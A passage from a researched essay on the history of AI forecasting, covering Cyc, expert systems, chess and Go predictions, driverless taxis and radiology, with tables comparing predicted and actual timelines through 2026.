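By the time Lenat died in 2023, his team had spent about 2,000 person-years and entered some 30 million rules and facts. That is nearly six times the predicted effort and 120 times the predicted number of entries, although a simple fact takes less work to enter than a rule. Both ratios are lower bounds, because Cyc never reached the point where it could learn mainly by reading. Lenat had been more careful than most forecasters, since he estimated the amount of work instead of guessing a date. But he treated the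 job as routine labor, when it also required an insight into how a machine could get this knowledge without people typing it in. Language models later learned much of it from ordinary text.

### The collapse

The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the main AI programming language, collapsed in 1987. General-purpose workstations had become cheaper and sold to far more customers. Companies that sold empty expert systems, for customers to fill with their own rules, found little demand. According to Senator, the main cost was always collecting the knowledge, so customers wanted a finished product for their own industry.

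Events matched much of the worst case that Drew McDermott had described and thought unlikely:

| Worst case described in 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses | It cancelled new spending on AI in 1988 |
| Japan's project fails and its government leaves computing | The project had almost no economic effect, but the government started another one |
| Every start-up company fails | The makers of Lisp machines lost their market, while four leading expert-system companies lasted until at least the late 1990s |
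| Researchers rename their projects | Many funding proposals avoided the term "AI" |

He had understood how a winter could happen but underestimated its probability. Ohlander's "nil" lasted four years.

The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s after spending ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). It built working parallel computers whose peak speed reached the lower end of the planned range, but it did not produce machines that could hold a conversation. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) praised the project's research on logic and parallel computing but judged its economic impact to be "probably close to zero". Bibel argued that the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's actual targets. This is a fair defence of the engineers, who met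 at least part of their technical goal. He also expected the economic effect to become enormous in the long run, but it hasn't. Modern AI does depend on parallel computing, but it runs neural networks on graphics processors, not logic programs on Japanese inference machines. Thayer Watkins of San José State University, drawing on a 1992 *New York Times* report, credits the project with the more modest benefit of training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

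Expert systems didn't disappear. Rule-based processing became an ordinary feature of databases and other business software, where few people called it AI.

### Narrower problems and measured scores

Soon after the panel's warnings, McCarthy used his president's message in *AI Magazine* (vol. 5, no. 3, 1984) to call for better research standards. The most effective new standard came from speech recognition, which DARPA had stopped funding in the 1970s. When the agency resumed funding in the mid-1980s, its program manager Charles Wayne required research groups to work on the same recordings and submit their results to a government laboratory for scoring.

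The laboratory scored each program by its word error rate, which is the number of words the program got wrong, missed or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone reads out twenty words and the program gets two wrong, misses one and inserts one, its error rate is 4/20, or 20%. Every group faced sentences it hadn't chosen, so a good demonstration no longer counted for much. The 1954 translation program would have failed such a test. Researchers in translation, text search and image recognition later adopted the same method.

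DARPA built this correction into how it funded research, so it outlasted the people who made it and did not depend on anyone remembering the 1970s. It also gave forecasters yearly results to extrapolate from, which they had lacked. Senator notes that funding in this period shifted from general approaches to AI towards specific problems, such as language processing and planning.

However, the scores were reliable only for the task that produced them. One early speech benchmark used questions about naval ships, read aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. By the early 1990s, the best programs got fewer than 5% of the words wrong, but when researchers first tested programs on ordinary telephone conversations, the error rate was around 50% or higher. Even a perfect score on the benchmark would have shown only that a program could transcribe the questions, since answering them was a separate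 task with its own test. Researchers also had to choose tasks that were cheap to score, so they had few measurements of common sense or of how well programs handled unfamiliar tasks. By 1995, forecasters had falling error rates for several narrow tasks, but no way to use them to predict when general intelligence would arrive.

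## Chess and Go: one estimate too short, one too long

Board games gave forecasters a clearer test than speech recognition error rates did, because a program either beats the world's best player or it doesn't. The best-known forecasts of when that would happen were too early for chess and too late for Go.

### Simon's forecast and Levy's bet

In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He was extrapolating from one program that played fairly good checkers and several that played rudimentary chess. He warned his audience that successful programs of this type were "still very few", according to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

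Hans Berliner, a chess master who later wrote chess programs, laughed at the forecast. His reasons, reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, were that the program Simon had written with Newell and Shaw had never played a tournament game and that he saw nothing in it that resembled even master-level play.

In August 1968, after the ten years had passed, McCarthy made a smaller forecast. He lost a friendly game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh, and told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy recalls in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) that he offered to bet McCarthy £500 that he was wrong. McCarthy and Michie took half each. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* page, Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California joined the bet later, and the stakes more than doubled.

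According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in playing a formal challenge match before 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he won his bet by beating the best program, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½ in Toronto.

Levy made bad forecasts too. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He was tempted to guess that no program would earn the title of International Master before 2000, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. But Chess 4.7 won a game against him in 1978, and he admitted that it was far stronger than he had thought possible. In 1988 the machine Deep Thought beat a grandmaster, the rank above International Master, in a tournament. It beat Levy 4–0 the next year. McCarthy had expected a program to win a match against Levy within ten years, but it took 21.

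Levy also bet on the endgame in which one side has a rook and a pawn and the other has only a rook. In 1974 he bet a group of programmers $100 that they couldn't make a computer play it perfectly within a year, and they paid without having managed to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov and lost a case of Scotch. Levy had judged the task by the difficulty of one method, looking ahead, which he thought would involve too many moves. A program could instead work backwards from finished games and store the right result for every position.

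In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, a successor to Deep Thought, played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Levy said he would stake his life on it that Kasparov could win 6–0. Kasparov lost the first game but won the match 4–2. After the match, Drew McDermott, who in 1984 had described a possible AI winter, told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, as he admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

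Simon's forecast took 40 years to come true instead of 10. He never accepted that it had been a mistake. In an e-mail exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called his four predictions of 1957 "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again. Berliner recalled him arguing that such predictions galvanize a field. That may be a reason to announce a goal, but people who plan around a predicted date need it to be accurate.

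### How Deep Blue worked

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of moves. It lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies and so on. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

A chess position has about 40 legal moves, so looking ahead twelve moves (six by each player) would mean scoring 40¹² positions, or about 17 billion billion. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once one reply refutes it. In the best case, this reduces the total to about 2 × 40⁶, or 8 billion positions.

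Deep Blue's 480 special chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes, according to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001). In that time the machine could usually search every line about twelve moves deep and follow some forcing lines much further.

The evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features of a position, and the designers set most of their values by hand. For example, a rook is stronger on a column with no pawn in its way, so the designers gave it a bonus there. They gave it about half that bonus if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, because the capture would open the column. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critically important in the second game of the rematch.

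People still disagree about whether Deep Blue beat Kasparov through speed or knowledge. Simon credited knowledge in the part of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that he wrote with Toshinori Munakata. He pointed out that Deep Blue had only doubled its speed since 1996. If pruning leaves four moves to consider at each step, doubling the speed deepens the search by half of one player's move (4^½ = 2), yet grandmasters saw a big change in how the machine played. The Deep Blue team had spent most of the year on the evaluation function.

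That explains the improvement between the matches, but not why winning took forty years. The 1996 machine had already won a game against Kasparov, and no computer of 1967 could have run either version at a useful speed. Simon had expected good rules of thumb to make huge searches unnecessary. Lack of machine capacity turned out to be a large obstacle in chess, although the founders had written in 1955 that it wasn't the main obstacle to AI.

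### A champion that could only play chess

Early researchers also misjudged what else a champion chess program would be able to do. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who say that the field's founders expected the essence of great chess to be "the core of human intellectual behavior" and the principles they found in chess to work everywhere else. Feigenbaum and McCorduck add that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. As late as 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

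Deep Blue couldn't recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won, as McDermott wrote. Its chips generated only chess moves, and its 8,000 features described only chess positions. Its search method was more general, but that method needs exact rules, a complete view of the position and an unambiguous result, which a translator or a household robot doesn't have. McDermott still called the machine "a little bit" intelligent. He rejected the popular argument that blind search can't be thought, on the grounds that a single brain cell is just as blind.

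McCarthy was less pleased, although he had once bet on such a program. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) he borrowed a colleague's comparison of chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is simple and breeds fast. He wrote that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race. Programmers had given up on making programs that chose promising moves as people do, and relied on many millions of times as much computation as a human player needs. He thought a program could play at champion level with enormously less. Kasparov later wrote that a smartphone app can be stronger than Deep Blue. This supports McCarthy's view, although phones have also become much faster.

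### Why the same method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The first player has 361 possible moves, and the average over a game is about 250 per turn. With alpha-beta pruning, looking twelve moves ahead would require scoring at least 2 × 250⁶ positions, or about 490 trillion. At Deep Blue's speed, that would take 45 days for each move.

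In three minutes, the same speed would allow a search about eight moves deep. The search would be useful only if the program could score the positions it reached, and nobody knew how to write that evaluation function. A chess program can get a rough score by adding up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns. In Go all stones are equal, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight that ends dozens of moves later. Good had guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. In 1965 he wrote that Go would be harder to program than chess because its principles depend more on judgement. He thought someone would have to formalize those principles or design a program that learned.

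After Deep Blue's victory, commentators treated Go as the real test. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told the paper that a program would have to "play smart like a person". McCarthy thought a program would have to divide the board into separate fights as people do, and said nobody knew how to program this. They had learned from Deep Blue that chess didn't require human-like thought, but they assumed that Go did.

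The first big advance came in 2006 from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that needed hardly any knowledge of Go. To score a position, a program finishes the game many times with mostly random moves and counts the wins. If White wins 60 of 100 such games, the position probably favours White. The program repeats this and spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. In 2007 Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players.

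In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, noted that chess had taken four times as long as Simon expected and predicted that brute-force search would produce a world-class Go machine within ten years. But in 2014 the leading programs still seemed far from that level. Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone beat a professional that March, but only with a head start of four stones. When *Wired* asked Coulom how long a program would need to win without a handicap, he said "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions. Later that year, a strong German amateur, Franz-Jozef Dickhut, beat Crazy Stone on equal terms, according to the encyclopedia article *Computer Go*.

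### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, studied those games and expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. In March 2016 he lost 4–1. The table uses that match as the end point for measuring the Go forecasts.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
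|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4.0 |
| McCarthy, 1968: a program beats Levy | 10 years | 21 years | 2.1 |
| Hut, 1997: a computer beats people at Go | 100 years or more | 19 years | 0.19 or less |
| Hsu, 2007: a world-class Go machine | 10 years | 8.4 years | 0.84 |
| Coulom, 2014: a program beats a top player | 10 years | 1.8 years | 0.18 |

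Coulom's estimate was about 5.5 times the actual time, a larger proportional error than Simon's, although Coulom was off by only about eight years and Simon by thirty.

DeepMind began building AlphaGo by training a neural network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The network processed the board much as an image-recognition network processes a photograph, and gave each possible move a probability. This policy network correctly predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. A search that uses it can focus on perhaps ten serious moves instead of 250.

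The policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This self-play changed the goal of training from imitating human moves to winning games.

DeepMind trained a second network, the value network, on another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. It learned to estimate who would win from a given position, and so served as the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write.

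During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with Monte Carlo tree search. It followed the moves that the policy network rated highly, scored the resulting positions with the value network and fast playouts, and returned most often to the moves with the best average scores. It then played the move it had examined most. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

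Forecasters who extended the record of earlier Go programs missed this because the decisive advance came from another field. Neural networks had transformed image recognition in 2012, and by the end of 2014 two research groups had shown that such networks could predict expert Go moves. There had been earlier hints. In the 1990s a backgammon program had become a top player through self-play, and in 1997 Simon and Munakata had recommended programs that learned patterns from published games and their own analysis. The amount of work also increased. Individuals and small groups had written most earlier Go programs, while DeepMind had a team of about twenty people and access to Google's computers. Coulom's estimate of ten years may have been reasonable at the old rate of work.

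AlphaGo didn't need general intelligence either. A DeepMind programmer had to place its stones on the board. Its successors had weaknesses even at Go. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo, a much stronger descendant of AlphaGo. He exploited a weakness that other researchers had found with a computer, slowly surrounding a ring of the program's stones, which it didn't defend in time. A system can therefore be far better than people on average and still lose to an opponent who looks for its mistakes.

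### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward that AlphaGo used in self-play. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws on chess and Go to argue that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a task into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use much more computation overtakes these programs. He considers search and learning the two methods that keep improving as computers get cheaper. The lesson is bitter because researchers lose work they were proud of. According to Sutton, Deep Blue dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who said that brute force wasn't how people played.

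Sutton was correcting how researchers choose methods, but his argument also applies to difficulty estimates. Bar-Hillel thought translation was impossible because nobody could write down everything a translator knows, and Go experts were pessimistic for a similar reason. By Sutton's rule, they should have asked whether a machine could learn the knowledge, and how much computation and data it would need.

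The history of chess is more complicated than Sutton's essay suggests. Deep Blue had thousands of hand-tuned features, and Simon's account of the 1997 improvement contradicts Sutton's. The first AlphaGo also began with human games. Later programs support Sutton more strongly. In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero, a more general version, used the same method to surpass the best existing chess programs. In 2023 the developers of Stockfish, the leading chess program, replaced the last of its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network, but human knowledge still helps its search, which is full of tricks refined for chess.

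Brooks answered Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks and assembling the training data. Image-recognition networks, for instance, work well partly because people built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling objected that games are an unusually favourable case, because a program can generate unlimited data by playing itself, which isn't possible with patients in a hospital.

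Welling's objection matters most for forecasting, since it identifies tasks on which more computation may not help much. Sutton also picked his examples after the general methods had won, and because his claim is about what happens "in the long run", no current failure can disprove it. Later research mostly supports him, though. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to his principles. This mainly shows what researchers chose to work on, and they may have been following fashion. Stronger evidence comes from another study the article cites, in which general techniques for stabilizing training did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

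Language models are the largest test of Sutton's rule so far. They became much more capable as developers trained them with more computation and text, which is what the rule would predict. But in a 2025 interview, Sutton was unsure whether they fit the rule, because they absorb so much human knowledge from that text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, but gave no date.

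## Driverless cars and radiology: from demonstration to dependable use

Developers of driverless cars and programs that read medical scans gather evidence slowly and face serious consequences for mistakes, because these systems can't improve through millions of harmless practice games as Go programs did. In the 2010s, forecasters who had seen good demonstrations of both were too optimistic in expecting dependable use within about five years. Only a decade earlier, other forecasters had been too pessimistic about driving.

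### From the desert to the promises for 2020

On 13 March 2004, DARPA held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, with a million-dollar prize for the team that finished fastest. Fifteen vehicles set off and none finished. The one that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles.

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, which used driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate. They wrote that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic weighs so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce the driver's behaviour. Bar-Hillel had argued similarly that machines would lack the knowledge needed for translation because nobody could write it down.

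DARPA held the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours. Its lasers found flat ground nearby, and its software learned what that ground looked like on camera to identify similar ground farther ahead, so nobody had to write a rule for what a desert track looks like. In 2007 six vehicles completed a DARPA race among other cars on the streets of a closed air base. Google then hired several members of the competing teams, and in 2010 it announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person behind the wheel.

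Levy and Murnane had overestimated the difficulty of driving, but engineers had also made the task easier as they improved the cars. The desert races were a poor test of the left turn across oncoming traffic that the two had used as their example. The organizers gave each team the route as a list of coordinates, and there were no pedestrians or oncoming cars. David Autor, an economist who had worked with Levy and Murnane, pointed out in 2014 that Google's cars relied on detailed maps that people had prepared by hand.

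Within a few years the people running the projects were promising a general service by about 2020.

| Who | Forecast | Later statement |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's driverless-car project | March 2015: his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years | March 2016: it might take three years or thirty, and honestly "a bit of both" |
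| Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla | December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years, "a much easier problem than people think" | July 2021: "Didn't expect it to be so hard" |
| Mark Fields, head of Ford | August 2016: cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | April 2019, his successor Jim Hackett: "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles" |
| John Krafcik, head of Waymo, as Google's project was by then called | March 2018: up to a million trips a day by 2020 | November 2018: "Autonomy always will have some constraints" |

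Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports just over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, or about 57,000 a day. Krafcik had predicted a million a day, but after almost three times as long as he had allowed, the service was at 6% of that number. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) tracks twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the start of 2026, and by his strict count none had come true.

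Urmson's revision was the most useful. He explained the enormous range of his estimates by saying that the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads, and much later to others. Waymo began in the suburbs of Phoenix, and at the start of 2026 it still had no date for starting service in cities with heavy snow. Musk's admission seems not to have changed how he made predictions. In October 2025 he said that Tesla would have 500 driverless taxis in Austin by the end of the year. In November he said that it would double its fleet there, from what Brooks estimates was about 30 cars.

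### Five factors of ten

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. Its owner could easily drive it for a month without seeing one. American drivers, including drunk and tired ones, have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The car would therefore make dangerous mistakes about 100,000 times as often as American drivers have fatal crashes.

Each tenfold improvement in reliability needs new evidence. If a car fails on average once in *N* miles, its chance of driving 3*N* miles without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5%. A team whose cars have driven 3*N* miles without failing can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in *N* miles. The last column shows how long this would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, the fleet that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND imagined in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

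| Failure rate to rule out | Miles needed without a failure | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 miles | 3,000 | 72 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 12 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 5 days |
| 1 in 1 million miles | 3 million | 50 days |
| 1 in 10 million miles | 30 million | 16 months |
| 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million | 14 years |

Each factor of ten also needs new engineering, because the remaining failures have different causes. At the top of the table, a team can find a fault, correct it and check the correction in an afternoon. Near the bottom, it may wait months for a single example, and if it then changes the software, the miles already driven are only weak evidence about the new version. Simulators save time, but their usefulness depends on which situations people have put into them.

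Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's driving-software team from 2017 to 2022, said in 2025 that each tenfold reduction in the failure rate took about as much work as the one before. If so, a team that takes three years to reach one failure in 1,000 miles needs five more years to reach one in 100 million, although its car already looks nearly finished. Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy describes the same mistake of assuming that little work remains because a system already performs well.

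Companies had public evidence of this pace. The figures in Google's first report to California's regulators, covering 2014 and 2015, work out to about one takeover by the human driver every 1,200 miles. In 2018 Waymo's figure was about 11,000 miles, an increase of roughly a factor of ten in three years. Few takeovers prevent a crash, so nobody could predict a launch date from these numbers, but they were a reason to doubt that a million trips a day were two years away.

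### Rare situations

The remaining failures come from a very large number of situations, each of which is unlikely. Brooks met one outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A driver was unloading a delivery for him from a lorry parked facing uphill, and the nine-foot load stuck out past the side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at it until it backed away, but it tried twice more. He thinks a person at Waymo finally told it to turn around, and that any human driver would have understood the scene at once.

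A power cut on 20 December exposed a different weakness when traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. By about 5 p.m., requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

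Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area that day. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though not all were at dark signals. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove itself away. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out.

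The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so each car could handle a dark signal. But the calculation above treats failures as independent, and during the power cut hundreds of cars needed help within the same few hours. No amount of ordinary driving would have exposed the fault, because it appeared only when a large power cut affected many cars at once.

### Driverless services in 2026

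Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities with a Waymo service at the end of October, and 15 more that the company listed as next. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In September 2026 it gave 1.53 million rides in California, 50% more than a year earlier, according to regulator data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Rides had fallen over the summer. Waymo stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents and began to return to them only at the end of July.

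Waymo compared its crashes over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. It found 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. It estimates that this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, or about 185 instead of 1,026. California's data, which include even the slightest contact, also show that the rate fell to 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest in seven quarters.

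Waymo did the comparison itself, but the difference is large enough to be strong evidence about injuries. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker, because 270 million miles would be slightly too few to meet the requirement in the last row of the table, even with no deaths.

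People still help driverless cars. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer questions from the cars' software, which can reject their answers, but they don't steer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that seven companies, including Waymo, refused to tell the senator how often remote workers give this help. All seven claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

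California's figures now partly answer the senator's question. From July to September 2026, remote staff helped Waymo's cars at 161,824 stops in the state, about one every 200 miles. The rate was the same as in the previous quarter.

A car that needs human help every 200 miles yet rarely hurts anyone would have puzzled a forecaster in 2015. Its designers made it stop when its software's confidence is low, which turns many possible crashes into delays. As a result, the cars became dependably safe well before they could drive without human help. Relying on that help makes the service expensive, and Brooks expects the rate of help to determine whether driverless taxis ever make a profit. The division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in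 California that quarter had no passenger.

### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018, when the promises were at their height, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and committed to grading them every New Year until 2050. Most of them were that something would not happen before a given year. He has never changed their wording.

| Prediction | Not before | What had happened by late 2026 |
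|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major American cities | 2025 | Five cities at the end of 2025, 15 in October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 cities |
| A driverless taxi between any two points in part of a major city | 2032 | San Francisco in 2024, with remote help |
| Electric cars reach 30% of American car sales | 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 |

His least accurate prediction was the 2032 date. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", which he counted as eight years early. He had predicted it would take at least 14 years, and it took about six and a half. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but differ from what companies had promised.

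Brooks's argument has some merit, because the companies had promised cars that needed no human help, and Waymo rarely drops him at his own door. But he introduced the heading only after the service existed. If he judged San Francisco by the looser standard he now uses for the fifty cities, he would have to mark his 2032 prediction wrong.

He may also have been slow to notice how fast Waymo was growing. In January 2026 he thought it had a good chance of doubling from five cities to ten that year, but it reached 15. In the middle of the year he still argued that 50 was out of reach because Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027. From 15 cities, it would have to grow a little more than threefold. That is still unlikely, because the 15 cities Waymo lists as next would bring the total only to 30.

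Brooks's record is nevertheless far better than the executives', and he didn't achieve it by always guessing late. He considers himself slightly too optimistic overall, and on electric cars he plainly was. Unlike the executives, he treated research, publicity, large-scale use and economic change as processes that run at different speeds. He estimates that the research behind a solid demonstration takes ten to twenty years, and that a finished product, even software, takes twenty or more to spread. This rule also applies to other technologies, though not perfectly. He admits that he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years.

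### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers who won the 2012 ImageNet competition, made the best-known forecast about medicine. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto in November 2016. He said it was obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, which most retellings leave out.

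Hinton's prediction was a reasonable extrapolation. Radiologists look at pictures, hospitals store millions of them with a diagnosis attached, and neural networks had recently become able to identify objects in photographs. In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford reported a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported one that beat six radiologists at finding breast cancer on mammograms. If Hinton meant accuracy on a narrow task under test conditions, his prediction came true in about three years instead of five, a ratio of 0.6.

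Reliability was harder to achieve than a successful demonstration. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia on X-rays from some hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others. Accuracy dropped in three of five comparisons. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, the hospital was a useful clue to the diagnosis regardless of what the patient's lungs looked like. Testing only on images from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

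Hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists despite the prediction that AI would replace them. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology training places in 2025, and that radiologists earned 48% more on average than in 2015. Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses a great deal of AI, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's talk.

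Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to read most medical images within a few years. This correction replaces a claim about a profession with one about a task. His account of what he had meant is a little generous, though, since his earlier advice to stop training radiologists applied to the whole profession.

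The best evidence for the combination comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. For the other half, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The program also marked suspicious areas.

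Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain that difference. This uncertainty matters because finding more tumours helps patients only if some of those tumours would otherwise have done harm. Interim results had also shown that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news service ecancer.

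The trial supports Hinton's correction more than his forecast. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial could not show how well the program would perform alone. It does show that hospitals can get much of the benefit without waiting for software reliable enough to work unsupervised.

### The rest of the job, and the law

A forecaster can learn little about a radiologist's job from how accurately software reads scans. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talked to other doctors, chose which scans to do, performed procedures and taught. If software took over only the interpreting, radiologists would still have nearly two thirds of their work, and doctors might order more scans if they became cheaper.

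Driving is a larger share of a taxi driver's job, but not all of it. When a passenger leaves a Waymo's door open, the car can't close it, so the company pays someone about $20, through an app called Honk, to do it. Other workers clean the cars and plug them in. Executives who predicted that removing the driver would make taxis cheap had left out these costs.

Legal approval adds delay even when the technology works. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles judges whether a driverless car is safe on the road, and the Public Utilities Commission then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates. In December 2022, Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and it got permission eight months later. In August 2026, the Commission approved an expansion that included San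 Diego, nearly nine months after the Department of Motor Vehicles had. San Diego's transit authority had objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys and that the service would harm taxi drivers, but the Commission's staff ruled that such arguments belonged in a different proceeding.

These delays, of eight months, are too short to explain the errors in the forecasts. A service promised for 2020 was still a small fraction of the promised size in 2026. Reliability problems caused most of the shortfall, and the law added to it mainly when the cars failed. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in 2024.

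In medicine, liability has more influence on what the software may do. A radiologist who signs a report is liable for it, but if a program works alone, its maker or the hospital is liable. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for a program that may report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it finds nothing abnormal. It passes every other image to a person.

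## Surveys and tournaments since 2016: language, coding and mathematics

The executives who promised driverless cars chose their own targets and rarely gave a probability with a date. Since 2016 several research groups have tried to avoid both problems by asking hundreds or thousands of people the same carefully worded questions, requesting probabilities and recording the answers before anyone knows the outcome. They also include people who think AI is far off and whose views a search for famous quotations would miss. But the forecasts for language, coding and mathematics were badly wrong, mostly because machines did the tasks years before the respondents expected.

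### Four surveys of AI researchers

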